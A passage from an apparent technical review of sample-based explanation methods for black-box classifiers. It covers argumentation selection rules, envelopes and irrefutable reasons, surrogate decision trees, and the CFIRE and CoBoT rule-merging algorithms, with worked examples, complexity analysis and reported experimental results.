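| Maximal set | People it explains |
|---|---|
| the three arguments for "no hike" | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| the two arguments for "hike" | 2, 4, 7 |
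| "no vacation" and "vacation" | all seven |
| "meeting" and "no meeting" | all seven |

The 2021 method selects every maximal set and keeps only the arguments that belong to all of them. No argument belongs to all four sets here, so the method keeps none and explains none of the seven predictions. In general, this rule keeps an argument *a* only if nothing attacks it, because if *b* attacks *a*, at least one maximal set contains *b* and therefore leaves out *a*.

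Choosing a single set instead can give everyone an explanation. With the third set, the model predicts a hike for people on vacation and no hike for the others. With the fourth, it predicts a hike for people without a meeting and no hike for those with one. Both accounts are coherent, and nothing in the data favours either. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier suggest weighting arguments by the importance of their features. That would not help here if the importance came from the same seven rows, because the vacation and meeting columns have opposite values in every row.

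### Which sets to select

The 2023 paper defines several selection rules. The table shows how many instances each explains in the hiking example and in the paper's running example, which has seven instances, three classes, eight arguments and nine maximal sets.

| Rule | Sets it selects | Hiking: explained, out of 7 | Three classes: explained, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sets | every maximal set | 0 | 0 |
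| Most arguments | the sets with the most arguments | 4 | 5 |
| Most instances | the sets that explain the most instances | 0 | 2 |
| Most classes | the sets with arguments for the most classes | 0 | 5 |
| Instances, then classes | of the sets that explain the most instances, those with arguments for the most classes | 0 | 5 |

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier recommend the last rule for banking and healthcare, where the people affected usually want an explanation. They recommend "most classes" for developers who want an overview of a classifier's behaviour.

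Selecting the sets that explain the most instances can still leave most instances unexplained, because tied sets may share few arguments. In the three-class example, the three tied sets each explain six instances, but the only argument they share explains two. In the hiking example, the vacation account and the meeting account tie and share no arguments.

Picking one of the tied sets at random would also be coherent, since each set is free of conflict. It would explain at least as many instances as keeping only what the tied sets share, because each set contains that shared part. But the explanations would then depend on a random choice, so two banks with the same model and data could pick different sets and give explanations that conflict with each other.

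The "most arguments" criterion can leave a whole class unexplained, because, as Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier warn, the largest set of arguments may support only one class. In the hiking example, it selects the three arguments for "no hike", so it explains the decisions for the four people who stay at home but for none of the hikers. A bank using this criterion could end up giving explanations to every accepted applicant and to none of the rejected ones.

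The rule is also sensitive to new data. Adding the eighth person from the lecture refutes "concert but no exhibition" as a reason not to hike. The four remaining arguments form two attacking pairs, which gives four maximal sets of two arguments each. All four sets tie and share no argument, so the rule now explains no one's decision. The four people who stay at home lose their explanations, although the new row contradicts neither "no vacation" nor "meeting".

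### Which combinations give coherence or success

A more permissive version of the fifth step keeps every argument that appears in at least one selected set. If the rule selects all the sets, this version returns all the minimal sample-based reasons, because every argument belongs to some maximal set.

According to a theorem by Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier about these combinations, an explainer satisfies coherence exactly when it keeps only the arguments that all selected sets share. It satisfies success exactly when it selects all the sets and keeps every argument that appears in at least one of them.

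Coherence holds because the arguments shared by all the selected sets belong to a single conflict-free set, so they cannot attack each other.

The claim about success doesn't hold in one case. The paper also defines a weaker form of "most instances", which discards a set only if another set explains all the same instances and at least one more. Combined with the permissive version of the fifth step, this rule always has success, because every instance has an argument in some maximal set, and the rule discards that set only if it keeps another that explains the same instance. In the three-class example, it drops two of the eight arguments and still explains all seven instances. But it doesn't have coherence, so users must still choose between coherence and success.

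### How many decisions get an explanation

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier tested four coherent rules on the five datasets they had used to measure conflicts. The table gives the percentage of instances that received an explanation.

| Rule | Recidivism | Adult | Lending | Diabetes | Titanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most classes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most arguments | 48 | 40 | 48 | 60 | 43 |
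| Most instances | 96 | 14 | 42 | 36 | 81 |

The cautious rule produces no explanations, which fits the earlier finding that almost every minimal reason conflicts with another. The "most classes" rule fails because these datasets have only two classes. A maximal set with arguments for just one class must contain all the arguments for that class, so there are at most two such sets. The rule can therefore discard at most two sets, and the remaining sets have no argument in common.

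The low figures for "most instances" come from ties. The arguments for one class never attack each other, and together they explain every instance of that class. With two classes, the larger class makes up at least half of the sample, so any one of the sets tied for best would have explained at least half of the instances in every dataset. But the arguments that survive explain only 14 per cent of the adult sample.

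"Most arguments" gives steadier results, between 40 and 60 per cent. One would expect these figures if the rule often selected all the arguments for one class and explained only that class, but this is only a guess, because the paper doesn't break the results down by class. Its main text also doesn't state how much of each feature space the samples covered in this test, so it is hard to predict the figures for the much sparser samples people have in practice.

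### What the method costs

Finding one minimal reason is fast, but this method needs all of them. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that a single instance with *n* features can have 2^(*n*/2) minimal reasons. One example of their construction has thirty yes-or-no features, grouped into fifteen pairs. One sampled instance has the value 0 for every feature. Fifteen instances of another class each have the value 1 for both features of a different pair and 0 for the rest. A reason for the first instance's class must rule out all fifteen others, so it needs a 0 from each pair. Either feature in a pair can supply that 0, so the first instance has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 minimal reasons in a sample of sixteen instances.

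The same sample shows how badly the selection rules can do. Each of the other fifteen instances has two minimal reasons, one for each of its 1s. "Most arguments" selects the 32,768 arguments for the first instance and leaves the other fifteen unexplained. A much smaller set would explain all sixteen instances. It uses one feature from each pair, explaining the first instance by its 0s on those fifteen features and each other instance by its 1 among them. These sixteen arguments don't conflict. But there are 32,768 such sets, one for each choice of features, and they have no argument in common, so "most instances" explains nothing.

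The argumentation method needs a complete list of minimal reasons for every instance in the sample. Some algorithms can list them for one instance in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. But that time depends on the combined length of the input and the output, and the output can be exponentially long. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues add that people usually prefer other algorithms in practice. In experiments by Marques-Silva and colleagues, listing 10,000 reasons for one instance took up to 139 seconds on average, not counting the preparatory step.

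Once the arguments are known, comparing the maximal sets can take a lot more computation. If each argument is a point and each attack is a line between two points, the maximal conflict-free sets are the maximal independent sets of graph theory. Their number can also grow exponentially. For example, twenty separate pairs of arguments that attack each other give 2²⁰ maximal sets, or more than a million. The cautious rule avoids this comparison because it depends only on which arguments are attacked.

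With two classes, "most arguments" can avoid it as well. All attacks then run between the arguments for one class and those for the other, so the graph is *bipartite*. In such a graph, the size of the largest independent set equals the number of points minus the largest number of lines that have no point in common. The hiking graph has five points and at most two such lines, so its largest set has three arguments. Standard algorithms find such a set in time polynomial in the number of arguments. They can also check whether a given argument is in every largest set, which is true exactly when deleting it makes the largest set smaller.

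This shortcut doesn't work for "most instances", because several arguments can explain the same instance, so counting arguments isn't enough. With three or more classes, the graph need not be bipartite, and finding a largest independent set is NP-hard for graphs in general. Even with two classes, an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of arguments can still be slow, because a sample of sixteen instances can produce more than 32,000 arguments.

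### Whether the surviving reasons are correct

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier write that their coherent rules guarantee correct explanations, but their theorem guarantees only that the explanations don't conflict. In their own example, one of the reasons that survives is false. Three of the rules ("most arguments", "most classes" and "instances, then classes") explain the class of the instance (0, 1, 0, 0) by the 0s in its third and fourth places. Earlier in the example, they suppose that the classifier puts the unsampled instance (1, 1, 0, 0) in a different class. That instance has the same two 0s, so the 0s aren't enough to determine the class.

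The hiking example leads to the same conclusion. The vacation account and the meeting account each make a prediction for all sixteen possible people. Each account is coherent, but they disagree about the eight people who have both a vacation and a meeting or have neither, so they cannot both be correct.

The cautious rule can also keep false reasons. In the exclusive-or example with two sampled instances, every rule keeps both false reasons because they don't attack each other. The cautious rule can discard true reasons too. If the hiking model really decides by vacation, "vacation" and "no vacation" are both sufficient reasons, but the rule drops them because false reasons attack them.

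*Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sample alone can guarantee that a reason is true only if it includes every instance that contains the reason. If one is missing, some classifier agrees with the whole sample but gives that instance another class. For example, "no vacation" applies to eight possible people, and the hiking table contains only four of them. None of the selection rules checks for missing instances, so surviving the selection does not guarantee that a reason is true.

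Selection might make a reason more likely to be true, even without guaranteeing it. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier could have tested this by checking every surviving reason against the whole feature space, which they had built for each dataset, but they report only how many instances the surviving reasons explain.

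## Accepting longer explanations that no other explanation contradicts

The argumentation method uses only minimal reasons, so it has to leave some decisions unexplained to avoid conflicts. An explainer that may also use longer reasons can explain every sampled instance without conflict. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui describe all the explainers that do this. They also study one that returns only reasons that conflict with no other sample-based reason.

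### Envelopes

An *envelope* is a set of sample-based reasons such that no two of them conflict and every sampled instance contains at least one of them.

The sample from the impossibility proof has several envelopes. Its three instances are (0, 1) with class 0, (1, 0) with class 1 and (0, 0) with class 2. They have five sample-based reasons: the three complete instances, "second feature = 1" for class 0, and "first feature = 1" for class 1. The two short reasons conflict at (1, 1), so no envelope contains both. Adding either one to the three complete instances gives a maximal envelope. These two envelopes match the two ways of repairing the conflict, each of which keeps one explanation short and lengthens the other.

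Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that an explainer has feasibility, success and coherence exactly when, for every classifier and sample, it draws all its explanations from a single envelope, gives each sampled instance at least one explanation, and explains an instance only with members of the envelope that are contained in that instance.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because members of an envelope never conflict. The other direction starts with the set of all explanations that an explainer with the three properties gives for a sample. Coherence ensures that no two of these explanations conflict. The three properties together imply validity, so every explanation is a sample-based reason. Success and feasibility ensure that every sampled instance contains at least one explanation. The set is therefore an envelope.

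The paper's formal definition of a coherent explainer is slightly stricter, since it requires each instance to receive every member of the envelope that the instance contains. The proof doesn't show that an explainer with the three properties always meets this requirement, and some don't. An explainer that returns a single reason per decision can have all three properties and still omit other members that apply.

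Building a coherent explainer therefore requires choosing an envelope for each sample. At least one always exists, because the sample itself is an envelope. This is because two different instances are never compatible, and each instance is a sample-based reason for its own class. Choosing this envelope gives the *trivial explainer*, which explains every instance by listing all its values. Each explanation covers only the instance it explains, so it is true of the classifier, and no new data can invalidate it.

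Even tiny samples can have many other envelopes. For example, if the sample for the exclusive-or classifier contains only (0, 0) and (0, 1), each instance has two sample-based reasons, its second value alone and the complete instance. None of these four reasons conflict, so an envelope can contain either or both of the reasons for each instance. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 envelopes, of which the paper lists five.

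### Irrefutable reasons

A maximal envelope can offer short explanations, but if there are several, choosing between them may be arbitrary, like choosing between tied sets of arguments.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui avoid this choice with *irrefutable* reasons. A sample-based reason is irrefutable if it conflicts with no other sample-based reason, including those the explainer would never return. Each sample has exactly one set of irrefutable reasons, because the full list of sample-based reasons determines which ones are irrefutable.

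This set is also the intersection of all the maximal envelopes. The proof starts from the fact that a sampled instance, taken as a reason for its own class, never conflicts with a sample-based reason. Suppose a sample-based reason *E* for class *c* is compatible with a sampled instance *y*. Since *y* has a value for every feature, it contains *E*. *E* has no counterexample in the sample, so *y* also has class *c*.

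Adding any one sample-based reason to the sample therefore gives an envelope, which one can enlarge until it is maximal, so every sample-based reason belongs to at least one maximal envelope. If a reason *E* conflicts with another reason *E*′, some maximal envelope contains *E*′ and so excludes *E*. If *E* conflicts with no other reason, every maximal envelope contains it, because otherwise one could add it without creating a conflict.

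The same fact implies that every complete instance in the sample is irrefutable, so the irrefutable explainer can always give an explanation. The cautious argumentation rule also keeps only what all the maximal sets share, but it often gives no explanation because it starts from minimal reasons alone. If a reason conflicts with a long reason, it also conflicts with any minimal reason inside the long one, so considering longer reasons doesn't eliminate any more minimal ones. The irrefutable explainer therefore keeps the same minimal reasons as the cautious rule and adds longer ones.

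In the hiking example, the cautious rule left all seven predictions unexplained. An irrefutable reason not to hike must contradict both minimal reasons to hike, "vacation" and "no meeting". The combination "no vacation and a meeting" contradicts both, and it applies to all four people who stay at home. An irrefutable reason to hike must contradict the reasons not to hike, which are "no vacation", "meeting" and "concert but no exhibition". For persons 2 and 4, "vacation, no meeting and no concert" is enough, and for persons 4 and 7, so is "vacation, no meeting and an exhibition".

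All seven people now have an explanation with two or three of the four values. If the model decides by vacation alone, the other values are unnecessary. The explanations are still true, because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when values are added to it.

### Testing a reason against all its rivals

Applying the definition directly would require listing all the sample-based reasons, and there can be exponentially many. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that it is enough to check one potential rival for each sampled instance of another class.

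Let *E* be a candidate reason for the class of *x*, and let *z* be a sampled instance of a different class. Let *z*′ be the values left in *z* after removing every value that contradicts *E*. The next step is to check whether *z*′ is a sample-based reason for the class of *z*, meaning that no sampled instance of another class contains *z*′.

If there is no such instance, *z*′ is a sample-based reason. It is compatible with *E*, because all the contradicting values are gone, and it explains a different class. It therefore refutes *E*.

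If such an instance *u* exists, no reason for the class of *z* that uses only values of *z* can refute *E*. A refuting reason would have to be compatible with *E*, so it could use only values in *z*′. But *u* contains all of those values, so *u* would be a counterexample to that reason too. Repeating the check for every *z* covers all reasons that could refute *E*, because every sample-based reason consists of values of some sampled instance.

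The test also detects ordinary counterexamples. If *z* contains *E*, none of its values contradict *E*, so *z*′ is the whole of *z*, and a complete instance is always a sample-based reason for its own class.

For each *z*, removing the contradicting values takes O(*n*) time and searching the sample takes O(*mn*). There are at most *m* such instances, so the steps in the paper's proof add up to O(*m*²*n*) time for the whole test, although the paper states the looser bound O(*m*²*n*²).

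An example from the paper has three sampled instances: (0, 0) and (1, 0) with class 0, and (1, 1) with class 1. They have six sample-based reasons: the three complete instances and the three single values "first feature = 0", "second feature = 0" and "second feature = 1". The table shows the test applied to the single values and to the complete instance (1, 1).

| Candidate | Explains class | Instance *z* of another class | Values left in *z*′ | Is *z*′ a sample-based reason? |
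|---|---|---|---|---|
| first feature = 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | second feature = 1 | yes, so it refutes the candidate |
| second feature = 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | first feature = 1 | no, (1, 0) contains it |
| second feature = 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | first feature = 0 | yes, so it refutes the candidate |
| both features = 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | none | no, (1, 1) contains the empty set |
| both features = 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | first feature = 1 | no, (1, 1) contains it |

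"First feature = 0" and "second feature = 1" refute each other because they conflict at the unsampled instance (0, 1). The irrefutable explainer can therefore explain both instances of class 0 with "second feature = 0", but it needs both feature values to explain (1, 1).

Coherence alone would allow shorter explanations. The reasons "second feature = 0" for class 0 and "second feature = 1" for class 1 form an envelope that explains all three decisions with one value each. The irrefutable explainer excludes "second feature = 1" because it conflicts with another reason, even though the explainer excludes that reason too. Because the explainer does not choose between the two maximal envelopes, it leaves out the short reasons that appear in only one of them.

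### Shortening an instance step by step

The irrefutable reasons for a decision include the complete instance and often many other long sets. An algorithm can find a minimal one by starting with all the values of the instance and trying to delete them one at a time. It keeps a deletion if the remaining set passes the test, and otherwise restores the value. For (0, 0) in the last example, deleting the first value leaves "second feature = 0", which passes. Deleting the second value as well would leave the empty set, which fails. For (1, 1), both deletions fail, so the explanation keeps both values.

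One pass is enough because an irrefutable reason stays irrefutable when more values from the same instance are added. A longer set applies to fewer instances, so it has no new counterexamples, and any rival compatible with it is also compatible with the shorter set. So a deletion that fails early in the pass would also fail later, when the set is smaller. Mencía and colleagues use the same argument to justify a deletion algorithm for a stricter type of reason.

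The pass runs the test *n* times, so it takes O(*m*²*n*²) time, compared with O(*mn*²) when the same deletion procedure looks for an ordinary minimal sample-based reason. The difference is unimportant for small samples. Mencía and colleagues found that the zoo dataset has only 59 distinct rows, so *m*²*n*² is less than a million. With a million instances, however, *m*² alone is 10¹², so even one complete test is slow. Mencía and colleagues list computation time and the size of the explanations among the shortcomings of the solutions proposed in 2024.

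### Why the explanations become long

The irrefutable explanation that Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui found for classifying the antelope as a mammal uses 14 of the 16 features, although "gives milk" is a sample-based reason on its own. The 14-feature explanation is minimal, but it may not be the shortest irrefutable one.

An irrefutable explanation for a mammal is long because, by definition, it must contradict every sample-based reason for each of the other six classes. "Has feathers" is one of those reasons, so the explanation must include "no feathers". If a reason combines several feature values, contradicting any one of them is enough. But the explanation must contradict all of these reasons at once, including those that fit the sample only by luck.

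When a sample is sparse, many conflicting explanations can hold in it by chance. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the zoo dataset, lists six possible values for the number of legs and two for each of the other 15 features. The feature space therefore contains 6 × 2¹⁵ = 196,608 instances, and the 59 distinct rows cover 0.03 per cent of it. An explanation that fixes 14 of the 16 values applies to only a handful of the instances in that space, so it barely helps a user predict how the classifier would treat other animals.

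The problem can be worse with more features. Take the earlier classifier with thirty yes-or-no features, whose output depends only on the first, and a random sample of 1,000 instances. One might start shortening the explanation of an instance *x* by deleting its value for the thirtieth feature. About 250 of the 500 or so sampled instances of the opposite class differ from *x* on that feature. Any such instance *z* refutes the shortened explanation unless some sampled instance of *x*'s class shares *z*'s value for the thirtieth feature and every value that *z* and *x* have in common.

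*z* and *x* typically share about 14 values, so an instance of *x*'s class has about a 1 in 2¹⁵ (32,768) chance of meeting this condition. The sample contains only about 500 instances of that class, so most of the 250 possible choices of *z* refute the deletion. The same calculation applies to every other feature except the first. Deleting the first feature's value also fails, because no instance of *x*'s class has the opposite value. The only irrefutable explanation for this sample is therefore almost certainly the complete list of thirty values, which is also what the trivial explainer gives, even though one value is sufficient.

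Real data are less scattered than a uniform random sample, and clusters of similar instances make refutations rarer. But the conflicts that Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier counted suggest long explanations are common even with much denser samples. The minimal reasons that conflicted with no other in their experiments are exactly the irrefutable ones, and these were rare even when half of the feature space was sampled. The irrefutable explainer can use the rest only after adding values to them.

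When the sample includes the whole feature space, the irrefutable reasons are exactly the sufficient reasons. All sample-based reasons are then true, so none conflict, and deleting values one at a time gives a minimal sufficient reason. The extra values therefore come from missing data and need not mean that the classifier is complicated.

### Irrefutable reasons can be false

The term "irrefutable" is misleading because it rules out only refutation by other reasons from the same sample. For the exclusive-or classifier with (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the sample, "second feature = 0" is an irrefutable reason for class 0. But it is false, because the classifier assigns (1, 0) to class 1, and it fails once (1, 0) is added to the sample.

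If a reason for class *c* is irrefutable, every sample-based reason that applies to an instance it covers is also a reason for *c*. This agreement is weak evidence if the sample contains nothing similar to that instance. Here, neither sampled instance has the value 1 for its first feature, so the sample gives no information about whether changing that feature matters.

An explanation can also stop being irrefutable without a counterexample. In one of the paper's proofs, the sample contains (0, 0) with class 0 and (1, 0) with class 1, which makes "first feature = 0" an irrefutable reason for class 0. The proof then adds (1, 1) with class 1. This instance is not a counterexample, because its first feature is 1, but it makes "second feature = 1" a sample-based reason for class 1, which conflicts with "first feature = 0" at the unsampled instance (0, 1). The explanation of (0, 0) must now contain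 both feature values. If the classifier assigns class 0 to (0, 1), then "first feature = 0" was a true reason, and the explainer has dropped it because of an instance that was consistent with it.

New data can also shorten explanations by ruling out false competing ones. The eighth person in the hiking example is a counterexample to "concert but no exhibition" as a reason not to hike. Explanations for hikers no longer have to contradict that reason, so "vacation and no meeting" becomes irrefutable for all of them. Mencía and colleagues point out that, of the 2024 paper's explainers that work from a sample, only the trivial one gives explanations that remain valid however the sample grows.

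Irrefutable reasons should still be true more often than the minimal reasons inside them, because adding values can make a false reason true by excluding its counterexamples but can never make a true reason false. The zoo example doesn't show how large this improvement is on real classifiers, because Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui assume only that the classifier is right about the 101 listed animals. They leave open how it classifies all other combinations of features.

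Coherence also holds only among explanations from the same sample. Suppose one auditor of the exclusive-or classifier samples (0, 0) and (0, 1), while another samples (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both use the irrefutable explainer and reduce each explanation to a single value. The first auditor explains class 0 by "second feature = 0" and class 1 by "second feature = 1", and the second finds the reverse. Each auditor's explanations are coherent, but the two sets imply opposite classes for all four instances.

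## Explaining a simpler model, or merging explanations into one set of rules

The irrefutable explainer gives long explanations because it never chooses between conflicting reasons. One way to get shorter explanations is to choose a single simple classifier that fits the whole sample and explain that classifier instead, as Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui do with their *surrogate explainer*. Other methods merge many local explanations into one set of rules.

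### One tree for the whole sample

The surrogate explainer first finds a classifier σ, the *surrogate*, that gives every sampled instance the same class as the black box κ. It then explains κ(*x*) with the sufficient reasons for σ(*x*), which hold for σ over the whole feature space. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui use a decision tree as the surrogate. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch for the value it finds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class.

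The explanations are coherent because they are all sufficient reasons for the same function σ and, by the theorem in the first section, sufficient reasons for a single function never conflict. They have no counterexample in the sample because σ and κ agree on every sampled instance. Each of these instances has at least one explanation, since the full list of its values is a sufficient reason under any classifier.

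LIME also explains a simple model instead of the black box, but it fits a new model for each instance. Two of these models can give different outputs for the same input, so the theorem doesn't cover explanations drawn from both.

A tree that agrees with the black box on the sample always exists. Two different instances differ in at least one feature, so a test of that feature separates them. Adding tests until every leaf contains instances of only one class gives complete agreement, and *m* instances never require more than *m* − 1 tests. Such a tree may overfit, meaning that it fits only the sample. Overfitting would be a fault in a model meant to predict new cases, but it is accepted in the surrogate explainer because the tree must agree exactly with the black box on the sample.

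Building the tree takes polynomial time. Standard algorithms choose each test by scoring how well it separates the classes. With *n* yes-or-no features, each instance passes at most *n* tests on its way to a leaf, and the algorithm considers up to *n* features at each test. The total time for *m* instances is O(*mn*²).

Explaining the tree is fast too. The tests on the path to an instance's leaf form a sufficient reason, but they often include superfluous values. A smaller set suffices exactly when it contradicts at least one test on the path to every leaf of another class. The tree has at most *m* leaves with at most *n* tests each, so checking this takes O(*mn*) time, and finding an explanation by trying to delete each value in turn takes O(*mn*²). The irrefutable explainer takes O(*m*²*n*²). The earlier hardness result for decision trees doesn't apply here because it concerned finding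 the best set of limited size.

### What the tree decides about unseen animals

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui built a tree for the zoo dataset with ID3, a classic algorithm that starts with the most informative test. Here that test is whether the animal gives milk, which separates all the mammals on the list from the other animals. The tree therefore explains the antelope by "gives milk" alone and the crow by "gives no milk and has feathers".

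The irrefutable explanation of the antelope applied to only four instances in the feature space, whereas "gives milk" applies to half of the space, or 98,304 instances. The second explanation is short because the tree classifies all of these instances as mammals, though only a few dozen of them are in the sample.

A tree that tests feathers first can also agree with the black box on all 101 animals. It explains the crow by "has feathers" and the antelope by "has no feathers and gives milk". The two trees give different classes only to a feathered animal that gives milk, and none is on the list. If the black box classifies such an animal as a mammal, the feathers-first tree's explanation for the crow is false. If the black box classifies it as a bird, the milk-first tree's explanation for the antelope is false. ID3 tests milk first because of how well that sorts the listed animals, which is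 no evidence of how the black box classifies an imaginary one. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui themselves call the selection of a surrogate "essentially an arbitrary choice".

Each sample gets its own surrogate, so new data can change an explanation even when the data don't contradict it. One of the paper's proofs uses a black box that returns the value of the second feature.

| Instance | Black box | Surrogate for a sample of (0, 0) and (0, 1) | Surrogate after adding (1, 0) |
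|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original surrogate explains (0, 1) by "second feature = 1", but its explanation of (0, 0) requires both feature values. The surrogate built after adding the instance explains (0, 0) by "second feature = 0", but its explanation of (0, 1) requires both values. Both single-feature reasons are true of the black box. The explainer no longer gives the first one, even though the added instance is a counterexample to neither.

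The arbitrariness shrinks as the sample grows, because the surrogate has fewer instances left to classify. If the sample covers the whole feature space, σ must equal κ, so the explanations are exactly the sufficient reasons for κ. The paper says that the irrefutable explainer has this property and the surrogate explainer lacks it, but its definition of a surrogate implies that both have it.

### The guess behind every coherent explainer

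An explainer can be coherent without fitting a tree or any other model. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that its explanations still match some surrogate. They start from an envelope, which is a conflict-free set of sample-based reasons that covers every sampled instance, and construct a classifier σ from it:

- If an instance anywhere in the feature space contains a reason from the envelope, σ gives it the class that the reason explains. An instance may contain several of these reasons, but then they are compatible, so coherence ensures that they all explain the same class.
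- If an instance contains none of the reasons, σ gives it an arbitrary class.

This classifier agrees with κ on the sample, because every sampled instance contains a reason from the envelope and no sampled instance is a counterexample to any of those reasons. Every reason in the envelope is a sufficient reason for σ by construction. One can write σ as a decision list with at most *m* rules, one for each sampled instance.

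Conversely, the sufficient reasons that a surrogate gives for the sampled instances never conflict and cover the whole sample, so they form an envelope. Choosing coherent explanations therefore amounts to guessing the class of every unsampled instance they cover. The explanations are all true exactly when all the guesses are right.

Longer explanations cover fewer instances, so they require less guessing. The trivial explainer, which lists all the values of an instance, covers only the sample and requires no guessing. In the hiking example, the irrefutable reasons found in the previous section, such as "no vacation and a meeting", happen to cover only people in the table, so they are true however the model classifies everyone else. The vacation account and the meeting account, by contrast, each require guessing the class of all nine people missing from the table.

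None of this shows how well a typical surrogate tree predicts the black box's outputs. One could measure this by comparing the two models' outputs on instances held back from the sample. Researchers who extract rules from black boxes routinely report such measurements.

### Merging local explanations into rules

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, describe a method that starts from attribution weights and ends with rules for the whole classifier. The name stands for "Closed Frequent Itemset Rules from Explanations". The features are numbers, and a rule is a *box*, which gives a range for each of several features and predicts a class for all inputs inside those ranges. The method treats each class separately:

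1. Collect the sampled instances that the black box puts in the class.
2. Compute attribution weights for each of them, and keep the features that account for more than 1 per cent of the total weight, ignoring signs.
3. Find sets of features that are important together in at least 1 per cent of these instances. Keep only sets to which no feature can be added without losing some of the instances.
4. For each set, draw the smallest box around the instances that share it. If the box contains instances of other classes, use a small decision tree to divide it into boxes that contain few or none.
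5. Pick boxes one at a time, each time taking the one that covers the most instances not yet covered, until the boxes cover the class.

The weights can come from LIME, KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients, which computes weights from a neural network's gradients. CFIRE runs all three and keeps the rules that best match the black box's predictions on the sample.

The researchers trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets and compared the rules with the networks' predictions on new data. They report the F1 score, which is 1 for rules that always apply and are always right, and falls when rules are wrong or leave inputs uncovered. The average score ranged from 0.41 to 0.96 across datasets. CFIRE produced better-than-chance rules for every class for all but 13 of the 700 networks. Rules selected from Anchors failed this test for 564 networks when limited to as many rules as CFIRE used. Without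 the limit, they failed for only 65 networks and had higher F1 scores than CFIRE on eight datasets, but this approach averaged 2.2 times as many rules as CFIRE.

Merged explanations can still contradict one another. CFIRE builds the rules for each class without comparing them with the rules for other classes, and Müller and colleagues do not require the classes' rules to be disjoint. Their paper gives an example from a network that predicts whether people donate blood. With LIME's weights, an amount between 250 and 4,250 implies no donation, while a recency between 1 and 4 together with an amount between 1,250 and 8,500 implies a donation. Someone with an amount of 2,000 and a recency of 3 satisfies both rules. With weights from Integrated Gradients, the rule for no donation uses only recency and time, and the rule for a donation uses only the amount. Because these rules share no features,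 some combinations of values satisfy both. The two sets of rules still match the network about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895.

When rules for several classes apply to an input, CFIRE uses the one that was most accurate on the sample. This tie-break turns the rules into a classifier with one answer per input, but the printed rules are not sufficient reasons even for that classifier. Every input where a rule loses to a rule for another class is a counterexample to the losing rule. To be true of the merged classifier, the losing rule would need extra conditions that exclude those inputs, making it longer.

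### How often merged rules collide

*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such collisions occur. Its *ambiguity* score is the percentage of test inputs to which rules for more than one class apply. The table gives averages for seven of the 14 datasets.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP: F1 | KernelSHAP: ambiguity (%) | LIME: F1 | LIME: ambiguity (%) | Integrated Gradients: F1 | Integrated Gradients: ambiguity (%) |
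|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.74 | 88.4 | 0.86 | 32.1 | 0.74 | 15.2 |
| Heloc | 0.87 | 79.3 | 0.87 | 30.2 | 0.85 | 29.4 |
| Autouniv | 0.43 | 58.5 | 0.41 | 45.8 | 0.44 | 37.8 |
| Spambase | 0.83 | 49.0 | 0.83 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 34.7 |
| Beans | 0.92 | 35.6 | 0.89 | 42.1 | 0.92 | 29.3 |
| Breastw | 0.97 | 19.6 | 0.95 | 16.9 | 0.91 | 14.7 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 7.2 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 0.39 | 9.9 |

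Fidelity and ambiguity are only loosely related. On heloc, a set of credit data, the rules from KernelSHAP and LIME match the networks equally well, but the KernelSHAP rules contradict each other on 79.3 per cent of test inputs and the LIME rules on 30.2 per cent. A high F1 score therefore doesn't guarantee that the rules agree with one another. Zero ambiguity is also a weaker requirement than coherence, because ambiguity counts only conflicts at test inputs, and rules that never conflict there can still conflict at other inputs.

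To reduce ambiguity, the researchers prune the rules after CFIRE has finished. For each rule, they count its wins, meaning the sampled instances whose class it decides after tie-breaking. *Safe pruning* removes rules with no wins, which leaves every prediction on the sample unchanged. A stronger version also removes rules with one win, then two, and so on, as long as accuracy on the sample falls by less than 5 per cent.

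They tested both versions on 2,100 sets of rules, one for each combination of network and source of weights. Safe pruning reduced ambiguity by 5 to 21 per cent of its original value, depending on the source of weights. The bolder version reduced it by 32 to 47 per cent and removed 31 to 45 per cent of the rules, while the average F1 score on test data fell by less than 0.1 per cent. Results varied widely between datasets, and on autouniv 30 to 50 per cent of inputs remained ambiguous.

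Müller and colleagues conclude that some tasks are intrinsically ambiguous. This may be true of short lists of boxes built separately for each class, but it can't be true of the tasks themselves, because the leaves of a decision tree never overlap and a tree can fit any sample whose instances are all different. The overlap results from how CFIRE builds rules, and pruning removes only part of it.

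### Boxes that split and merge

A later algorithm, CoBoT (short for "Constructive Box Theoriser"), prevents some overlaps during construction. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) present it in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, where they propose keeping a permanent record of a classifier's behaviour and a set of rules that must fit the entire record. The idea comes from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory should agree with everything observed but need not be true of what lies beyond observation.

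CoBoT processes one observation at a time. It asks the black box for the class and LIME for the weights, and selects up to three features with the highest positive weights. Each selection of features has its own collection of boxes. What happens next depends on that collection:

- If the selection is new, CoBoT starts a collection with a single box that contains only the new observation.
- If a box of the right class already contains the observation, nothing changes.
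- If no box contains it, CoBoT creates a box for it alone and then tries to merge boxes.
- If a box of the wrong class contains it, CoBoT dissolves that box, gives each observation inside a box of its own, and then tries to merge boxes.

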